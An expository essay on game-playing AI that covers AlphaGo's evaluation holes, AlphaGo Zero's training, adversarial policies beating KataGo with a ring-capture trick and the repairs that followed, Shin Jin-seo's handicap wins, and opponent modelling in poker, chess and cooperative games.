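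Two papers aim to make policy-space response oracles (PSRO) more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games played to fill in the table of results as the main use of computing time, and proposes a version that doesn't need them. The table grows quickly as policies are added. If each of two players has 100 policies, it has 10,000 entries, and giving each player one more policy adds 201. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play needed to train new policies.

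Cheaper training would let developers keep more varied opponents for the same money, which should help against cycles and shared errors. But the new policies would still be approximate best responses. If the learning algorithm never finds a winning trick, no opponent in the collection will use it, so the main program won't practice against it.

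## Did later Go programs remove the weakness?

DeepMind fixed the mistake from the fourth game within about three months. According to wineandgolover's forum thread about Huang's talk in Leiden, the newest AlphaGo reportedly found the correct reply to move 78. Another contributor, yoyoma, who had watched a recording, thought DeepMind had mostly just trained the program for longer.

One correct reply is weak evidence that the general problem was gone. The team knew which position to check, and a program can learn to handle one position while still misjudging others. After the talk, an audience member asked how many more such weaknesses AlphaGo's network had.

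AlphaGo's evaluation had probably contained several holes. The physicist Hsu (2020), summarising an interview with Silver, writes that they showed up in roughly one game in five, and that Silver had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose one game because of them. At that rate, the chance of at least one hole appearing in five games is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An interview in Communications of the ACM calls these persistent holes "delusions", which fits a fault in the value network better than a fault in the search.

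### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master, the next version to appear in public, played top professionals online around the new year and won all 60 games, a run Morris (2017) covered for Fortune in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, whom Scientific American describes as the world's top human player, by three games to none.

Master still began its training with human games, but it learned mostly from self-play. According to Okun, Silver told the audience in Wuzhen that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available.

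If Master had still lost one game in five, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been about 1 in 650,000, so it was clearly more reliable than the version Lee played. But 60 wins are still compatible with a loss rate of up to about 5%. They are also poor evidence of how Master would do against an opponent who could look for a weakness over thousands of practice games.

### What AlphaGo Zero changed

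DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. According to Hsu, Silver said that the team invented AlphaZero, the more general version of the same method, partly to eliminate the holes. The other motive was to learn without human data. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

AlphaGo Zero started training by playing random moves. In its first training run it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and a second run with a larger network produced 29 million games in about 40 days. It used no rollouts, and its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history.

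A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It had one output for move probabilities and another for the expected result. It was also a residual network, a newer design that makes very deep networks easier to train. When Silver and colleagues tested the two changes separately, each raised the program's rating by about 600 points.

The network also learned from the search. In AlphaGo Lee, the priors apparently came from a network that imitated amateurs, so whatever the search discovered about a move left its prior unchanged. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move of self-play and recorded π(a), the share of visits that each move a received. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

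l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p(a) equal the search's shares π(a), and the third discourages very large weights.

If the network gives a move a prior of 1%, but the search finds that it works and spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the move's training target is 60%. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a higher prior for that move and can look further ahead.

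This works only if the search tries the move in the first place. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to the priors for the current position during self-play:

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The numbers η(a) are random and add up to 1, and a handful of moves usually get most of the total. A move that the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 would normally receive no visits in 1,600 simulations. If the noise gives it η = 0.2, its prior rises to about 5%, which is enough for about 80 visits if the move looks as good as the alternatives.

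The noise helps less with a trick that takes several unlikely moves, because it applies only to the current board position, not to positions deeper in the search tree. If it favours any particular move about once in 40 turns, it favours three particular moves in a row only about once in 64,000 attempts. AlphaGo Zero also varied its play in the first 30 moves of each training game by choosing moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. After that, it always played the most visited move.

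Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting during training that earlier research had led them to expect. In an online question-and-answer session, Silver attributed this to the search, which improves the policy so much at each step that the network is less likely to lose what it has learned. This stability is some evidence against cycles, but weaker evidence against errors shared by successive networks. A new network replaced the old one if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it, and those games can't reveal a mistake that both make.

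After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Each player had two hours, as in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's tensor processing units, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11.

DeepMind made AlphaGo far stronger without having it model particular opponents. AlphaGo Zero's search still used one network to choose both players' moves, so it predicted that every opponent would play as it did. Its 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee is better evidence of its strength than of the holes having gone, because AlphaGo Lee was a related program that did not search for them.

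AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It learned ladders only late in training, although human players learn them almost first. A program that learns this way could be superhuman overall and still lack something a beginner knows.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outside researchers have looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the program AI Sensei used to review the fourth game. David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and many professionals study with it.

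In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an **adversarial policy**, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. As in the experiment by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero, the attacker played against a frozen version of its target. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

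Unlike AlphaGo's search, the attacker's search used its own network only on its own turns and drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. The attacker therefore had an explicit and very accurate model of its opponent, which AlphaGo never had of Lee.

The attacker started with random weights. To give it early wins, the team first trained it against a weak, early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

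The first attacker found the same kind of passing trick that worked against the AlphaZero copy. It won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo played without search. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was about to lose by 86. This attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo.

The team then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still matter, and the attacker lost all its games. They trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness that also exists in Go as people play it.

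### The cyclic attack

The second attacker wins by capturing a very large group that KataGo could easily have saved. The group forms a ring around some of the attacker's own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, described the method in stages:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
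3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It cuts off the ring's last way to survive before KataGo defends it.

In a typical game, KataGo's estimated win rate was above 90% before move 10, because the attacker's opening was so poor. The attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring for more than 100 moves after that, until move 189, and Pelrine thought that a player with only a few months' experience might have found a way.

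KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate in the fourth game against Lee also stayed high for several moves after its mistake, but KataGo's error lasted much longer and was more extreme.

Wu suggested that networks have trouble judging whether a ring-shaped group is safe, and that such groups are normally very rare. He later proposed that the network learns to check a group piece by piece, and that this method breaks down on large groups. A ring could plausibly cause errors because a check that follows the stones returns to its starting point and may count the same liberties again.

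Wang and colleagues found some traces of the problem inside the network. They compared its internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The signals were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th differed sharply. They didn't work out what those parts calculate.

### Why more search was not enough

In these tests, the attacker used 600 visits per move, while the team varied how much KataGo searched. The team estimated that KataGo is stronger than any human from about 128 visits per move.

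| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Searching that much lowered the attacker's win rate, but by far less than one would expect from a program that was already superhuman with a tiny fraction of that search.

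Pelrine examined ten lost games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits per move. In each, he found the last position where KataGo could still have won and let it search longer from there. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the attacker in these games was an earlier version that had trained only against small amounts of search.

KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid the finished attacker's traps. The team sampled 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. The average was 8.4 moves, compared with 6.4 in the games with little search. The team also took five positions from games where KataGo had used one million visits and gave it a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

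This is useful evidence on the dispute over move 79 in Seoul, because extra search did little here to make up for faulty evaluation. An opponent who can delay the capture by two turns forces the program to search much more.

### Why beginners could beat the attacker

The attacker played Go at a novice level. In a month on the KGS server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17-kyu. A team member who was himself a novice beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other.

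The attacker gives up most of the board in exchange for one capture. This works against KataGo, which leaves the ring undefended. A person who sees the encirclement stops the capture by adding a stone or two, leaving the attacker far behind. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the attacker's search modelled people as playing like KataGo without search. But the attacker's opening moves were bad against anyone, and the team doubted that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it much.

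These results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues had expected cycles to matter less as skill increases. Their hypothesis may still hold for ordinary players, who rarely meet anyone trained to exploit one opponent. But a program can evidently be very strong on average and still lose to a much weaker one.

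The attacker's success also depended on how well it modelled its opponent. In four of ten games that it lost, the attacker could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. One cause was that its search assumed KataGo would play without looking ahead and so would not defend. A slower search that also simulated KataGo's search found the right move in such cases. With this search, an older version of the attacker won all its test games.

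### People using the attack

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then used the method himself, without a computer's help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Ordinary skill could not have overcome that handicap, so his win must have come from a specific fault in the program.

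Pelrine had no access to the network's move probabilities during these games. He relied on a single habit, KataGo's failure to defend a surrounded ring, which is a model of the opponent in the simplest sense. He didn't need to predict individual moves.

Other programs had the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had beaten leading professionals 20–0. Other people have since used the method against both programs and against Fine Art, the Chinese program in which Lee had noticed a bug in 2019. His description is too vague to tell whether it was the same weakness.

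KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Strong players don't normally build such positions, because a competent human opponent would punish the attempt. A program trained to find such weaknesses discovered the trick, which people could then learn easily.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a program trains on attacks that have beaten it. Go players online found other ring shapes that fooled KataGo, and he added those too, until such games made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play.

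The original attacker lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023.

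A different attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits with a new trick that didn't involve a ring. It got KataGo to sacrifice two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone but couldn't, because the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network had an input that marked the moves the rule forbids.

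In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Another cyclic attacker, using a larger and longer ring, then won 56% of its games against the strongest network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits. The original attacker had won more often, so the repairs had made KataGo harder to beat. However, a human expert was still able to reproduce these attacks by hand.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair of their own. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training in each round, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained after the final repair, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

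The team also trained a new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it attacked. It won 81% of its games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so this repair protected KataGo better when it searched longer.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo, like AlphaGo, uses a convolutional network, which applies small pattern detectors across the board. The team built a Go program around a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly affect how any other part is processed. If small detectors had caused the weakness against rings, the new program should have avoided it. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. But an attacker that was adapted to it won 78% of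 their games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program lost a large share of its games to a new attacker. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the search budgets differ and so does how much each attacker was trained.

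The nine rounds of repair did not fix the basic misunderstanding. To a person, the rings in successive rounds looked much alike and were about equally easy to defend. KataGo learned to handle each kind it had met but handled the next one badly. It seems to have learned many particular shapes instead of the general rule that a surrounded ring needs two eyes like any other group.

Since convolutional networks were not the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both players make the same errors. They inferred this by elimination, and they acknowledge that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. Training an equally strong program against more varied opponents would be a better test.

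*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* suggests that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely, since defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Over the paper's nine rounds of attack and defence, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The paper also suggests that policy-space response oracles might produce the necessary variety of attacks automatically.

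The program could also keep learning while someone is attacking it. KataGo's network, like AlphaGo's in Seoul, doesn't change during a match, so a trick that has worked once will probably work again. If the program updated after every loss, the attacker would at least have to keep finding new tricks.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

People have also beaten strong programs without such a trick, but with handicap stones. In December 2019, soon after he retired, Lee played three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with two stones again.

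In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who leads the world rankings, played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won two. He took Black with two handicap stones in every game. The website Live in the Future dates the first game to 17 July, and the other two followed at two-day intervals.

| Game | Handicap | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two stones | KataGo | Heavy defeat for Shin | – |
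| 2 | Two stones | Shin | 4.5 points | 299 |
| 3 | Two stones | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

The figures for the second game come from *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The figures for the third come from *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026), by the South Korean journalist 권.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, and the organisers stopped it from searching while Shin was thinking. AlphaGo had the same two hours as Lee and could search during his turns.

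Shin changed his approach after losing the first game. He told reporters that he had aimed to win all three, but now thought even one win would be difficult. He opened the second game with a very long corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked, although he came under pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing.

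Before the third game, Shin announced that he would avoid fights and take secure territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Yonhap news agency, describes a game that followed this plan. KataGo opened differently than in the first two games, but there was no large battle. At move 80 Shin attacked and built a framework from the top side into the centre, which he then turned into territory. He kept counting the score until the end.

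Lee had looked for a complicated fight in 2016 because he started without a lead, whereas Shin started well ahead and needed the game to stay simple.

观察者网 puts that lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99% before KataGo had played a stone. By that estimate, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him in both games but not by enough to win.

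Even a perfect player giving Shin two stones would almost certainly start in a lost position, so a handicap win doesn't show that KataGo has a hole in its knowledge. The match does show that on those days the gap between Shin and KataGo, playing at 20 seconds per move, was smaller than many people had thought. The Chosun Ilbo newspaper, cited by 观察者网, considered the wins very significant because KataGo had previously dominated professionals at two stones. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) calls Shin the first professional to beat it with that handicap in an official game.

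Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin had only a 25% chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. KataGo's results when it starts behind also depend on how well it can trouble its opponent, and it has special settings for handicap games.

PC Gamer's headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is right only if it means an official series, because Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a handicap. Shin and Pelrine won in opposite ways. 羊城晚报 explains Shin's caution by saying that when a program leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a good continuation ready. That assumption is usually safe when the program faces an ordinary opponent's moves, but Pelrine won because the group KataGo had left undefended really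 was about to die.

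## When does modelling the opponent help a game-playing program?

Pelrine could use the same trick against KataGo repeatedly because the program didn't adapt. A person can drop a habit at any moment, so a program that relies on that habit may lose more than it could have gained.

### What it costs to exploit a habit

Suppose a rival at rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 points a round, but it loses every round if the rival switches to scissors. Balanced play, which picks each hand a third of the time, averages zero points a round against any rival.

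A player can also choose something in between.

| Strategy | Average against the habit | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced play | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy never plays scissors, because it loses to the rival's favourite hand, but sometimes plays rock in case the rival switches to scissors. It achieves two thirds of the maximum gain with one third of the risk.

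In some games, a program can gain from predicting its opponent only by risking an equal loss. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures how far a strategy falls short of the best possible result, first when its prediction of the opponent is right and then when it is wrong. In matching pennies, the two shortfalls always add up to at least 2. Balanced play falls short by 1 in both cases, while trusting the prediction completely falls short by 0 if the prediction is right and by 2 if it is wrong.

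The player also has to discover the habit. The rival who favours rock would typically play it ten times in 20 rounds, but a balanced player plays it ten or more times in about 9% of such runs. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* handles this uncertainty by keeping a set of strategies that very probably includes the rival's real one. Its method exploits the rival only after enough observations.

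### Restricted Nash responses

Much of the theory comes from poker research in the 2000s. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling pointed out that many opponent-modelling programs could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they failed to model. They proposed choosing only among strategies whose worst-case loss stays below a fixed limit. Finding the best of these strategies took too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

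*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a more practical method, the **restricted Nash response**. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes it as a game that starts with a chance event only the opponent sees. With probability p, the opponent must play as the model predicts, and otherwise it plays freely and as well as possible. The program calculates an equilibrium of this altered game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and 1 gives the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the resulting strategy.

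In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted response is balanced play when p is below two thirds. The rival can then use the free rounds to make up for the extra rocks, which leaves nothing to exploit. Between two thirds and eight ninths, the response is the middle strategy in the table. Above eight ninths, it is to play paper every time.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded up to 5 million hands played by each of seven poker programs, modelled each program from how often it chose each action, and calculated responses to the models. One of the seven, A60, was a failed experiment with serious weaknesses. The results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

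| Strategy | Against A60 | Against a near-equilibrium program | Average over all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | 0 | +56 |
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to the model of A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |

The best response won a very large amount from A60 but lost to each of the other opponents. The restricted response won nearly three quarters less from A60, but that was still six times as much as near-equilibrium play won, and it lost little against the others.

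Even small errors in a model reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their makers had run the same calculation. The best response to the first won 75 when played against the second, compared with 106 for the best response to the second. With restricted responses, the same mismatch reduced winnings by only 6.

The amount of data needed is a larger obstacle. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that restricted Nash responses need many observations and can overfit the model. Playing 5 million hands at 20 seconds each would take more than three years without a break, while Lee and AlphaGo played five games.

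A program can need less data if it prepares several responses in advance and learns only which of them works. Johanson and colleagues tried this with four restricted responses in matches of 1,000 hands. Their program won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did, even against two competition programs it had no models of. A version that chose between four best responses did badly against those two.

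### Exploiting an opponent without added risk

A restricted response accepts some risk, but *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the result of equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

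The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected score even against equilibrium play. The program keeps a running total of what it has gained from gifts and risks no more than that total when it exploits the opponent.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every hand does equally well against balanced play. But if an opponent sometimes fails to show a hand and forfeits the point, each forfeit adds one point to the program's total. With a total of one, the program can safely play paper for a round, since it can lose at most one point. If the opponent plays scissors, the total falls to zero and the program returns to balanced play. Rounds that the program wins through balanced play don't add to the total, because those wins are luck and the opponent will win as many on average.

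Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for a game as large as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only that their program will do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with.

This weaker guarantee would mean little in Go. The attacks on KataGo suggest that a strong program may lose nearly every game in the worst case, and any strategy meets that standard. Gifts are also less useful than in poker, because a perfect Go player doesn't need them in a won position and has nothing to protect in a lost one.

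### Poker champions that ignored their opponents' habits

The best-known poker programs of the 2010s did not model individual players. In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus played four leading specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand.

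Libratus learned from its opponents during the match. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that it tracked which bet sizes its opponents were using to find holes in its strategy, then calculated better replies to those bets. He contrasts this with opponent modelling, which makes a program's strategy specific to one opponent and open to counter-attack. Libratus's repairs held against any opponent. AlphaGo had no process for making such repairs between its games with Lee.

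Libratus also used gifts within a single hand. If an opponent had already made a costly mistake, Libratus could give back up to the cost of that mistake in some lines of play and remain as safe as before. This gave it more freedom to improve its play against the other cards the opponent might hold.

Pluribus, a later program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each hand against five professionals from a group of 13. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could study that player's tendencies. Pluribus used a fixed strategy that did not depend on who was playing. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

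They give two reasons for not exploiting opponents. A program that leaves equilibrium play can itself be exploited, and the existing methods needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

These wins prove that a program can beat professionals at poker without modelling them. A good model might still have helped, but nobody ran the same match with a version that adapted to its opponents. The professionals were also a poor test of exploitation, because the closer a player is to equilibrium, the less there is to exploit.

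Pluribus did make one general assumption about other players. When its search stopped before the end of a hand, it assumed each player could continue in any of four ways: with Pluribus's own precomputed strategy, or with a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This kept Pluribus from settling on one-sided play that works only if the others never adjust. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, assumed only one way of continuing.

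### Programs that learn to exploit weak players

Results from 2026 make a better case for exploitation, though in much smaller games. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) added a memory of earlier hands to an existing self-play poker design. They trained the new program against strong versions of itself, older versions, and deliberately flawed players that were too aggressive or too cautious.

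In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.5 for the original design. In the even smaller game of Kuhn poker, it won 0.38 compared with 0.03. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the trained program, its winnings fell by about half. Nothing else about the program had changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that opponent modelling helps. AlphaExploitem stayed close to equilibrium play against strong opponents and also did well against flawed players it had not met in training.

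All the flawed players followed fixed, hand-written rules, so, unlike Lee, none of them could notice what the program was doing and respond.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, allow for opponents who do respond. Their program starts with equilibrium play and repeats these steps at intervals during a match:

1. Count how often the opponent has chosen each action in each type of situation.
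2. Pick out the actions whose frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play, after allowing for chance.
3. Build a model that assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence.
4. Calculate a restricted response to that model.
5. Work out the most that any opponent could win against this response, and use it only if that amount is within a set limit.

The last step keeps the program's expected loss within the limit even if its model of the opponent is wrong, though the program may then gain nothing from using it.

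Against one opponent with many small deviations, a response with p set to 0.5 kept 46% of the maximum gain at 6% of the exploitability. Li and Huang also used the same data to try a simpler method, which switched at random between equilibrium play and the best response between hands. It exceeded the limit almost 14 times over.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, switching is a poor compromise. A player who plays paper in a random third of the rounds and the balanced strategy in the rest gains 0.08 a round and risks 0.33. The middle strategy in the table gains twice as much for the same risk.

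Small deviations took a long time to detect. A cautious program that waited for proof that full exploitation would help never exploited any of 12 opponents whose errors were small and widely spread. In a larger version of Leduc poker, Li and Huang's own program often failed to confirm a deviation before a short match ended. A program may also have to try unusual moves to learn how an opponent responds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case limit to those exploratory moves.

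None of this is easy to apply to Go, because Li and Huang's final check requires examining every possible reply to the program's strategy, which is feasible only in small games.

### Chess and Go against weaker players

In chess and Go, modelling the opponent helps most when the program starts behind or needs a better result than perfect play by both sides would give. Chess programmers had a crude version of this, called **contempt**, long before AlphaGo. This setting makes a program value a draw as slightly worse than an even result, so that it keeps playing for a win against a weaker opponent.

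In an invented example, a program can either force a draw or play on. Against an equal opponent, playing on would bring 25% wins, 45% draws and 30% losses. With half a point for a draw, that averages 0.475 points, less than the 0.5 from forcing the draw. Against a weaker opponent, playing on might bring 45% wins, 40% draws and 15% losses, an average of 0.65 points. A program with contempt plays on in both cases, so on average it gains 0.15 points against the weaker opponent and loses 0.025 against the equal one. Draws were impossible in the Seoul match, so this form of contempt would not have helped AlphaGo.

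Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns through self-play, has a form of contempt based on the rating gap between the players. Its developers also trained special networks for games in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen. On the chess website Lichess, bots using these networks have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down.

A bot that gives odds starts from a position that is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so it wins by finding moves that people answer badly. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search built for this. It refines the opponent's replies only up to a set number of visits, then keeps drawing them from the moves that looked good at that point, as if the opponent had stopped thinking. Joshi reports a large gain in strength in odds games.

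This assumption suits a human opponent better than the accidental one that may have produced AlphaGo's strange moves in the fourth game, because an opponent with a limited search finds the obvious replies and misses those that take long calculation. But the bots also had special training, so their wins over grandmasters don't measure what the opponent model contributed.

KataGo has a similar setting for handicap games. In some of its training games, one side searches more than the other, and the network receives the ratio as an input. Before a real game, the operator can set this ratio to indicate, for example, that KataGo searches four times as much as its opponent. KataGo then rates difficult positions as more winnable and plays more aggressively when it is behind. The setting represents a weaker Go program, which may not make the same mistakes as a person. Shin's two wins with two handicap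 stones show that a program with such settings available can still lose to a strong professional who keeps the game simple.

Other networks predict human play directly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes Maia, a chess network trained on Lichess games to predict people's moves instead of finding the best ones. Its nine versions were made for different ratings, and each was most accurate for players near its own level. Maia predicted about half of human moves, more than ordinary chess programs did. In 2024 Wu released a comparable KataGo network that imitates Go players of a chosen rank or professionals of a chosen period.

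With such a network, AlphaGo could have based its priors for Lee's moves on professional games instead of amateur games on KGS. That might have raised the probability it assigned to the wedge, although Redmond hadn't expected the move either.

Predicting moves accurately does not by itself make a program stronger. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob and colleagues (2022) combined a human-move predictor with search in chess and Go. The combination played better than the predictor alone and also predicted human moves more accurately, presumably because people look ahead too. But the predictor only imitates people, so beating it doesn't show that a human model would improve a program that already plays better than people.

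Models of a particular person are harder to build. *Learning Personalized Models of Human Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia to individual players and improved its predictions by a few percentage points. The method relied on thousands of recorded games from each player, so the shortage of data on Lee would be a problem here too.

### Why the minimax guarantee does not cover partners

If the opponent of a minimax program plays worse than the program predicted, the program is guaranteed to do at least as well as it predicted, because each player's loss is the other's gain. This guarantee doesn't hold with a partner who shares the program's goal, because the partner's mistakes lower the result for both.

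Two cooks keep meeting in a narrow corridor. If both step to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and score one point. Otherwise they bump and score nothing. Two copies of a program playing this game might learn in self-play to step left every time, which gives them a perfect score, but the same program scores zero with a person who always steps right.

Minimax play treats the partner as someone trying to cause a collision, so it would choose a side at random and score 0.5 on average. A program that predicts the person's side correctly 90% of the time scores 0.9, well above the 0.5 that minimax guarantees.

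When two people walk towards each other, both stepping to their left is an equilibrium, and so is both stepping to their right, but they collide if one steps left and the other right. Johanson and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum game, players who choose strategies from different equilibria are still in equilibrium, with the same value. Go is such a game, so its players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

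Many situations lie between pure conflict and pure cooperation. For these, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a response that depends on the program's confidence in its prediction and its risk tolerance.

Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied the problem with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to make and serve onion soup without getting in each other's way. Programs trained through self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. The team then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and used that network as a training partner for a new program. The new program generally did better with people, although the benefit varied between kitchen layouts.

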